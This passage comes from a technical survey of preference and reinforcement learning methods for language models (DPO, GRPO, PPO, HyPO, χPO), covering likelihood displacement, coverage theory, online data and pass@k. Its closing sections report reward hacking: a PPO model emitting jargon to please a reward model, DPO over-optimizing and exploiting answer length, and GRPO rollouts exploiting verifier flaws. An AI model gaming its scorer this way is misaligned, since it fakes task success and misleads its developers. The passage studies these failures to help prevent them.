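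Deng and colleagues added a term that penalizes falls in token likelihood to prevent the decline. It applies only to rollouts with zero or positive advantages, and only when the likelihood of a whole step, such as a search query, has fallen. With a weight of 0.2, the term kept GRPO stable on all four models, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters and had all collapsed within 300 steps without it. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse of one 3-billion-parameter model from about step 200 to step 220.

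For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 48.0% with the term and 35.0% with GRPO alone. The GRPO figure came from an earlier study's best checkpoint before collapse, so the two runs were not perfectly matched. The difference in stability is more convincing because it appeared in all four models.

Sampling new answers does not rule out displacement, then, because a penalty on one rollout can still lower the probability of similar good ones.

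### Settling on one valid format

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers to a single style without making any of them malformed. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied this by training models from scratch, so they knew which answer formats the models had seen. The pre-training data included mathematics solutions in two styles of code and in ordinary prose. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

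Most of their detailed results come from PPO, but they also trained models with GRPO. They report that the reinforcement learning methods consistently converged on a dominant style. A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to one code style, TinyGSM, within the first pass through the training problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. However, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct fell slightly by the end of training, probably because the answers had become less varied.

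A format that produces more correct answers earns more reward on average, so training tends to make it more common. But the model does not always converge on the format that was most accurate or most common at the start. In one experiment, 62% of the model's answers were initially in a code style called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% were in TinyGSM, yet the model converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data, the initial mix was similar, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. The final model was less accurate than the one that converged on TinyGSM.

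The format a model settled on also depended on its size. With the same pre-training data, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM code, while a 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, which had been its least common format at first.

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept the smaller model answering in prose some of the time. Its single-answer accuracy was about the same as before, and its chance of finding a correct answer in 64 attempts no longer declined.

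## What does training on the model's own new answers add?

Online training can help a model in two ways. The model gets feedback on the answers it currently gives, so it learns to stop giving the bad ones. It may also discover good answers that it rarely gave before. Feedback is much easier to get than these discoveries, but discussions of "exploration" often don't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a model gives a malformed answer 10% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time. A group of 16 rollouts will probably include a malformed answer, but it has only a 1.6% chance of including an excellent one. Sampling is therefore more likely to provide feedback on common mistakes than to discover rare good answers. GRPO's reliable formatting in the equalizer study is an example of what this feedback can do. Good answers can also come from outside the model's samples. Stylianou and colleagues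 added the peaks of the reward surface to their DPO pairs, which gave the model good settings it had missed.

### What offline training needs from its data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example of what can go wrong without feedback. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B each half the time and never gives C, and the only preference pair says that A is better than B. As in the earlier example with malformed answers, the DPO loss ignores the answer outside the pair. A policy that gives C 90% of the time, A 10% of the time and never B therefore has the same loss as one that always gives A.

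PPO avoids this because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy samples. If the policy starts to give C, the ratio of its probability of C to the reference model's becomes enormous, and so does the penalty. In the example, the penalty works even though the reward model mistakenly scores C at 10 and A at 1.

The example is extreme because it assumes that people always prefer A to B, which requires an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can also fail with ordinary preferences and small errors. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of A and B by 0.1 each (with the true rewards shifted so that Z(x) = 1). The difference between them is still correct, so the error doesn't affect the loss. But the policy gives each answer only exp(−0.1/β) times the probability it should, and C gets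 the rest, which is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

Song and colleagues analyze this problem in terms of coverage. In their main setting, the pairs come from the reference model, and coverage measures how well its answers represent those that some other policy π might give:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires one constant C to work for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it to work only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to have any performance guarantee. Its shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers. Online RLHF has a similar bound with the local constant, which is never larger than the global one and can be much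 smaller.

RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because its policy can't move as far from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so another policy can do better on the RLHF objective only if its gain in reward exceeds its penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from the reference model. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can take any value.

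Global coverage is almost impossible for a language model. It must hold even for a policy that always gives the same answer, so the reference model has to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. C would have to be at least that large, which would make the bound useless. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for RLHF can be weak too, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some answers vastly more likely. The theory identifies a risk in offline training but does not predict how much worse the results will be.

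Models also generalize beyond the answers they have seen. Song and colleagues prove that for a simple policy whose scores are linear in an answer's features, DPO can favor the best answer even if the data doesn't include it. In their example, no answer in the data becomes more likely, so likelihood displacement can sometimes be useful.

The result for online training assumes a learned reward, but scores from a verifier or a table of votes are also bounded, so the limit on drift should also apply to GRPO if it has a KL penalty. Without that penalty, training discourages a strange answer only after the policy has sampled it and it has scored badly.

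### HyPO: DPO with a penalty on new samples

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which needs no reward model. It adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The DPO term uses recorded preference pairs. For the KL term, the current policy generates new answers to the prompts, and the algorithm compares the policy's probability for each answer with the reference model's. Training then lowers the probability of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does. The new answers don't need labels.

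HyPO can penalize the shift toward malformed answers that the DPO loss does not. In the earlier example with chosen, rejected and malformed answers, with β = 1 and λ = 1, the HyPO loss is 0.69 for the untrained policy, 1.14 for the mostly malformed one and 0.41 for the mostly chosen one. The policy with 50% malformed answers has a loss of 0.80, also higher than the untrained policy's, which was not the case for any of the five earlier losses. The result depends on λ, because at λ = 0.1 the mostly malformed policy has a loss of only 0.25, below the untrained policy's 0.69.

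Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the training three times for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

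Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also trained on UltraFeedback, separately with DPO and HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a similar benchmark scored out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO with a reward model had in published results. One likely reason is that the KL term measures how unusual an answer is, not how good, so HyPO penalizes an excellent new answer as much as an equally unusual bad one.

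### Why a separate reward can help

A gap between DPO and reward-based training may also have causes other than coverage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied models too limited to represent the true reward or the best policy. They first assumed unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
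|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | They tie if the two models can represent the same rewards, and online DPO can then beat both; otherwise either can win |

A verifier or a table of votes supplies the reward directly, so a weak reward model is no longer a concern. If the score measures what people want and the policy is small, training on the score should in theory work better than DPO. This advantage comes from the reward itself, since DPO can do worse in this case even with online sampling.

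With limited data, a reward model can also learn more from each pair. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model needs on the order of k log d pairs, while DPO needs on the order of d. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, that is about 92 pairs compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. DPO needs more because the right probability for the first token also depends on how good the possible second tokens are, which mixes the simple reward with the reference model's probabilities.

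The experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with another model providing the "true" reward. Reward learning did better than DPO's implicit reward when preference data were scarce. The experiments support the theory, but only with an old, small model.

Online methods beat DPO in most published comparisons, but it is not obvious why. The reward model in online RLHF learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both approaches lead to the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the policy's implicit rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

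One explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging answers from the preference pairs. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

To test this against other explanations, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training to keep the optimizer the same. They found evidence against several of the other explanations, including that online methods do better only because they stay closer to the reference model. They describe their own hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, and don't claim to have ruled out the others.

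The puzzle mostly disappears when a verifier supplies the reward, because checking a new answer can provide information that the recorded pairs lack. A table of votes is an intermediate case. It contains only judgments already collected, but GRPO can look up a score for any answer it samples, while DPO gets only the winner of each pair.

### How fresh do the answers need to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta and New York University tested this on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model wrote the training answers, and the researchers varied the synchronization interval, which is the number of updates between refreshes of that copy. An interval of 1 is fully online training. In the offline runs, all the answers came from the model as it was before this training.

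For mathematics, a verifier determined the reward by comparing final answers with known ones. For DPO, the researchers paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, skipping prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. The table shows accuracy on three tests.

| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
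| DPO, interval of 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, interval of 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests, so most of the gain over offline DPO did not come from the GRPO loss. The published standard errors reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, so the small differences among the online and semi-online methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The gap between these methods and offline DPO is more convincing because it appears on every test.

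However, part of the gap in the mathematics runs may come from a difference in the reference model. The researchers updated it along with the copy in the semi-online and online DPO runs but kept the original for offline DPO. This let the online policies move further from the starting model at the same β.

The instruction-following runs do not have this problem, because every method kept the original reference model. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The reward came from Athene-RM-8B, a published reward model, so these runs are not evidence about training without a reward model. Each cell gives the benchmark score with GPT-4-1106 as judge, then the score with GPT-4o as judge.

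| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3 / 21.3 | 32.0 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 / 38.3 | 39.4 / 38.2 |
| DPO, interval of 10 | 81.6 / 59.4 | 61.1 / 43.0 |
| DPO, interval of 5 | 78.7 / 60.7 | 58.5 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 / 60.1 | 62.8 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 / 55.0 | 59.1 / 54.3 |

Offline DPO again came last among the trained models. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, which method did better depended on the judge. Training with an interval of 100 was too unstable for this task. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered all of it.

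"GRPO" in this study leaves out the same two divisions as Dr. GRPO. Raising the group size from 4 to 8 improved MATH-500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, and a group size of 12 gave 57.6%. A version of online DPO that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one did about as well as using one random pair, which suggests that DPO lost little by discarding the other answers.

A model trained on mathematics and WildChat together in a single run did well on both kinds of task, scoring 57.3% on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. Training on mathematics first and WildChat afterwards gave a higher Arena-Hard score of 61.2, but MATH-500 accuracy fell to 33.3%, well below the untrained model's. The opposite order gave 54.7% on MATH-500 and 62.3 on Arena-Hard. All these runs used online DPO.

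### Entropy loss, length collapse and instability

One side effect of training on fresh answers was a loss of entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. In the mathematics runs, average entropy fell sharply with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. It did not appear to fall with offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on the training answers, which for offline DPO came from the model before this training, so a fall in the trained model's own entropy would not have shown up.

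Entropy fell less in the instruction runs, perhaps because a graded reward leaves more room for gradual improvement than a right-or-wrong one. The researchers tried to prevent the drop in the mathematics runs by adding a reward for entropy to DPO, but could not keep entropy stable throughout training.

Some online DPO runs on mathematics also collapsed into very short answers, and their validation reward fell. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the answers DPO was trained to prefer tended to be shorter. The collapse occurred in runs that kept the original reference model, and updating the reference model helped prevent it. In the instruction runs, answers grew longer instead, because the reward model tends to give longer answers higher scores.

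DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. The researchers reduced this by increasing a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus this constant. If the constant is tiny, even gradients close to zero produce updates of normal size, which may be mostly noise. A larger constant shrinks these updates. GRPO was also less stable when the researchers restored the division by answer length.

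Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answers, one of the remedies for displacement, did not help. The chosen answers were not losing much probability in these runs even without it.

### When other models' answers work better

A model's own answers are not always the best training data for DPO. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either answers that other models had written for the UltraFeedback dataset or new answers from the model being trained. PairRM, a learned preference model, labeled all the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

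| Source of answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained most from training on its own answers. Zephyr did best when trained on the dataset first and then on its own answers. Phi-2 did slightly better with training on the dataset, but all its scores are so low that the differences may be noise.

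Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so it first needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer. Once it writes good answers more often, high-quality pairs help more. They tested this on Zephyr with answers from Llama-3, which were better than those in the dataset but less diverse. Before any DPO, training on the Llama-3 answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while training on the dataset raised it by 12.7. After a round of DPO on the dataset, training on the Llama-3 answers added 8.6 points, while training on more of the dataset added 3.0.

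The dataset seems to have shown Zephyr good answers that it could not find by sampling from itself, and training on its own answers then gave useful feedback. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing between the two sources by having the preference model compare the policy's answers with the dataset's, then training on whichever win more often. This method predicted the better source in most of their tests, but not for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers.

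These results are compatible with the benefit of refreshing answers during training, because Sun and colleagues tested who should write the answers, while the Meta researchers tested how often to refresh them. Sun and colleagues used a fixed set of the model's answers in each round, so their first round on "own" answers resembles what the Meta researchers called offline DPO.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct counterexample in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images one token at a time, with DPO and GRPO. For each of 5,600 prompts, GRPO sampled four images and learned from all of them, while DPO used the best and worst of four images the model had generated beforehand. Four of the five reward sources were learned models of human preference or image quality. The fifth was the set of scoring tools from T2I-CompBench,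 the benchmark that supplied the training prompts.

DPO scored higher than GRPO on T2I-CompBench with all five rewards, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. The gap was largest with the benchmark's own tools as the reward, where DPO scored 57.8 and GRPO 50.0, compared with 38.6 before training. On GenEval, a benchmark with shorter prompts of a different style, GRPO scored higher by 0.6 to 1.9 points with all four rewards tested. With two of them, DPO scored below the untrained model's 78.0.

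Offline training can therefore outperform online training on the task it trains for, at least with images and small groups. GRPO's advantage on GenEval is small, and Tong and colleagues report a single score for each setting, without error estimates. Most of the rewards were learned, so the study also provides little evidence about how the methods compare without a reward model.

### Does GRPO find new solutions?

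GRPO explores only by sampling from the current policy. It gives no bonus for unusual answers and cannot reward an answer that is never sampled.

To find out whether training produces new solutions, researchers compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and use the estimate that *Flat-RLVR* (2026) and many other papers adopt:

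$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, for example if it makes the model reliable on an easy problem but unable to solve a hard one that it used to solve occasionally.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@64 |
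|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 53% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a similar reversal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and many researchers took it as evidence that such training only makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. The studies below all use tasks whose answers a program can check, since pass@k has no obvious meaning when people disagree about which answer is right.

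*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which training shifts probability among solution strategies that many problems share. With a KL penalty and idealized updates, the trained policy has the same form as the optimal policy in DPO's derivation, so strategies that start with zero probability stay at zero. Training can also shift probability away from strategies that work on a few hard problems and toward those that work on many easy ones.

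*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model rarely solves. Correct answers to these problems are too rare to appear reliably in GRPO's groups of sampled answers, so training does little to protect them while it changes the model on other problems. In a test with 3,000 prompts, GRPO consistently lost such solutions across random seeds. A variant that kept the policy close to the starting model on these prompts preserved them.

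Two other results from 2026 show how small the measured losses can be. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this result "decisive", but those scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the model lost only one.

*Flat-RLVR* tested which problems a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Averaged over five tests, the model solved 57.7% of the problems both before and after GRPO training, 6.3% only before, 5.4% only after, and 30.6% neither time. It therefore appeared to gain about as many problems as it lost, though some of the gains and losses may be luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt has only about a 54% chance of being solved in 256 attempts, so it could easily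 appear lost or gained even if its success rate had not changed.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports much clearer gains on a different task, turning descriptions of programs into formal specifications that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning improved a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it raised the share of problems solved from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model had not, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved.

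The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 problems with more attempts. But 256 failures in a row would be unlikely if its success rate on a problem were above about 1%. Correct solutions were therefore very rare at best before training, and training made them frequent enough to find in practice. *AuXSpec* also cites evidence that long training expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. This could help explain why results differ in mathematics, which Qwen models already handle well.

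Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, so strictly speaking, training only makes existing answers more or less likely. But a solution that starts with a probability of one in a million is new in practice to someone who samples 256 answers, because they would almost certainly not have found it before training. The evidence from 2026 does not support a general rule that training on a model's own answers never extends what it can solve in a realistic number of attempts, but it does show that GRPO can make a model lose rare solutions while its average accuracy improves.

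Sampling alone is still a weak way to learn to solve problems that the model almost never gets right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new methods are also those where every rollout fails, so GRPO learns nothing from them. It argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards on these problems become informative, and proposes a curriculum to provide it.

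## Does reward hacking disappear when no reward model is trained?

GRPO and PPO both reinforce any rollout that scores well, including bad answers that the scorer overrates. This can badly degrade the model being trained when the scorer is a learned reward model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The reward kept rising, but after one pass through the training prompts, the model won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting version on AlpacaEval 2.0. Asked for help with slides about chip design in aerospace, a model trained this way replied with a nonsensical string of technical and cosmic terms.

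Without a reward model, the policy has no network whose mistakes it can exploit in this way. DPO trains on labels for answers that someone has compared. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so impressive vocabulary doesn't raise the score. If a rule is correct and covers everything the developer wants, the policy can raise its score only by getting better at the task.

That argument is sound, but few rules cover everything a developer wants, and DPO's labels cover only the answers in its training pairs. Pan and colleagues describe reward designs in general, including rules, as proxies for the true answer. Removing the reward model removes one kind of error from the proxy, but the policy can still exploit the others.

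### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO has no separate score for the policy to raise, so what reward hacking means for it is not obvious. The nearest equivalent is the DPO loss, which falls as the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers grows. Over-optimization then means that the policy keeps fitting the recorded pairs more closely while its new answers get worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provided the first broad evidence that this happens. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the human preferences in the TL;DR dataset, using seven values of DPO β. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods that keep DPO's implicit reward but change the loss. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' rewards, and SLiC stops widening the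 gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

With all three methods, the summaries' win rate rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell as it increased further. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

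With a low β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, most runs reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined. Training had not yet used any pair twice, so the decline cannot come from memorizing repeated examples.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula that earlier researchers had found for learned reward models:

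$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the quality of the answers, and a and b are constants that depend on the setup. Quality peaks at one distance and returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For example, if quality peaked at a divergence of 20, it would be back to its starting value at about 148. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

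DPO's training statistics gave no useful warning of the decline. One common statistic is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. Among models of the same size, neither this share nor the loss was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who uses a reward model can at least notice the reward rising while quality falls. With DPO, the developer has to generate new answers and judge them to detect the decline.

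A fall in the preferred answers' probability is not a reliable warning sign either. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own output. Over the reference model's own answers, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) is −D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which is zero when the two models match and negative when they differ. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose as this average began to fall and declined only after it fell further. Some likelihood displacement is therefore normal in successful DPO training, and how far the probability falls matters more than whether it falls.

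The study used GPT-4 instead of human judges, and its main experiments covered only summaries from fairly old models. Additional runs with Gemma2-2B and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data showed similar trends.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss ignores answers outside the pairs. In their example, one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same, even if it gives each only 1% and the rest to other answers. Such disagreements are common in preference data, so the problem can arise without the extreme preferences that Xu and colleagues assumed.

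### Longer answers as a shortcut

Length is one of the easiest features for DPO to exploit. If the preferred answer were the longer one in 65% of pairs, a model that learned only to prefer longer answers would rank 65% of the pairs correctly, not far below the 70% that Fu and colleagues' reward model achieved on its own test data.

Even a slight preference for length can change a policy greatly. Suppose the implicit reward rises by 0.01 points per token and β = 0.1. An answer 50 tokens longer than another then gains 0.5 points, which multiplies its odds relative to the shorter answer by e⁵, or about 148.

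Park and colleagues had earlier found that answers kept getting longer during DPO training, while the win rate stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in log(π_θ/π_ref) answer length could explain. Length explained more in smaller models, and more when a high β kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features first when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

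They also added a length correction to the DPO loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model had higher win rates after adjusting for length, but over-optimization continued and may have worsened. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the model trained with the ordinary loss. Length is therefore only one of the features DPO can exploit, and the others remain after correcting for it.

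*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* treats length bias as its own research area. Removing this bias from the reward is difficult even with a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, which trains a reward model with one output for length and another for quality, then uses only the quality output. The policy they trained with ODIN wrote answers about four times as long as the starting model's and won none of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

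### Rare answers and pessimistic training

A fixed dataset provides the least information about answers that rarely appear in it. If the reference model gives an answer 0.1% of the time, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of its answers would contain that one about twice. If it won both comparisons by chance, training could assign it a high implicit reward.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, concluded that an algorithm that uses a fixed dataset better than DPO does can avoid much of this over-optimization. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), follows a principle called pessimism. When the data leave several possibilities open, the algorithm assumes one of the less favorable ones is true, so an answer with little evidence behind it has to look much better than the others before training favors it.

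χPO makes a small change to the DPO loss. Writing z for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO's implicit reward is β log z and χPO's is

$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

The new term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence penalty, and it grows with the ratio itself rather than with its logarithm. Suppose training makes a rare answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while barely changing the others. At β = 0.1, that answer's implicit reward must be about 0.7 points higher than theirs under DPO and about 100 points higher under χPO. χPO keeps the log term because the chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which would invalidate DPO's derivation. χPO also caps the difference in implicit reward inside the loss.

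The table shows the best policies under the two methods in two simple cases. In the first, training wrongly scores an answer with a reference probability of 0.1% 1 point higher than all the others. In the second, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and one really is worth 1 point more.

| Method | Probability of the overrated rare answer | Probability of the better common answer |
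|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 88% |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, DPO learns almost perfectly from good evidence, but the lucky answer ruins the result. Raising β to 0.5 fixes this but leaves the worse common answer with 12% of the probability. χPO avoids both problems because it restricts large increases in the probability of rare answers far more than it restricts a choice between common ones. Huang and colleagues give an example in which no value of β lets DPO match χPO.

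They also proved a guarantee. For any policy π chosen for comparison, the policy π̂ that χPO learns satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. J is a policy's true average reward, n is the number of pairs, R is the range of the true reward, V limits the differences in implicit reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor.

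χPO's guarantee depends on C(π), which measures how well the reference model's answers cover the comparison policy. C is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 50%, but 1,000 if that probability is 0.1%, in which case χPO needs about 500 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. The reference model has a C of 1, so with enough data χPO should never end up much worse than the reference model. DPO, by contrast, needs global coverage even if the reference model's answers cover the best policy well.

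Other pessimistic methods have weaker guarantees or are harder to use. An earlier algorithm with a similar result works only for policies that are linear in known features of the answers. Several researchers had proposed adding a likelihood term to DPO as a form of pessimism. This gives the DPO+NLL loss, described earlier as a remedy for displacement. Huang and colleagues show that it provides the same guarantee only if the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition, which language models do not meet.

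χPO's guarantee also rests on assumptions that may fail in practice:

- The pairs must come from the reference model, so the guarantee does not apply to a dataset of other models' answers.
- The model must be able to represent the best policy under the new penalty.
- People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee for preferences in general.
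- The best β depends on C(π) for the comparison policy, which the developer does not know. A default choice makes the bound grow with C rather than with its square root.

The factor e²ᴿ can also make the bound very loose, because it grows from about 7 when rewards span 1 point to about 22,000 when they span 5.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the "true" reward in the guarantee is whatever explains the annotators' choices. If annotators overvalue long answers, an algorithm that learns their preferences perfectly will train the model to write answers that are too long. Pessimism protects against a shortage of data, but it doesn't correct labels that measure the wrong thing.

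### Exploiting a verifier

GRPO's sampling can turn up exploits as well as good solutions. If one in 10,000 of a policy's outputs exploits a flaw in the verifier, a run with 100,000 rollouts will include about ten such outputs, and each will receive a high reward. DPO on fixed pairs doesn't sample new outputs during training, so it can learn an exploit only from those pairs or by generalizing badly from them.

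GRPO reinforces exploits most strongly on the hardest problems. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts make an honest attempt and fail, while one passes the verifier with an exploit. The exploit's advantage is 3.87 and each honest attempt's is −0.26. On an easier problem where half the rollouts pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of only 1. Without division by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage would be 0.94 and the passing rollout's would be 0.5. The division therefore roughly doubles the exploit's weight relative to a pass on the easier problem.

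A verifier that checks only final answers can also be accurate and still reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that such rewards can reinforce that reasoning.

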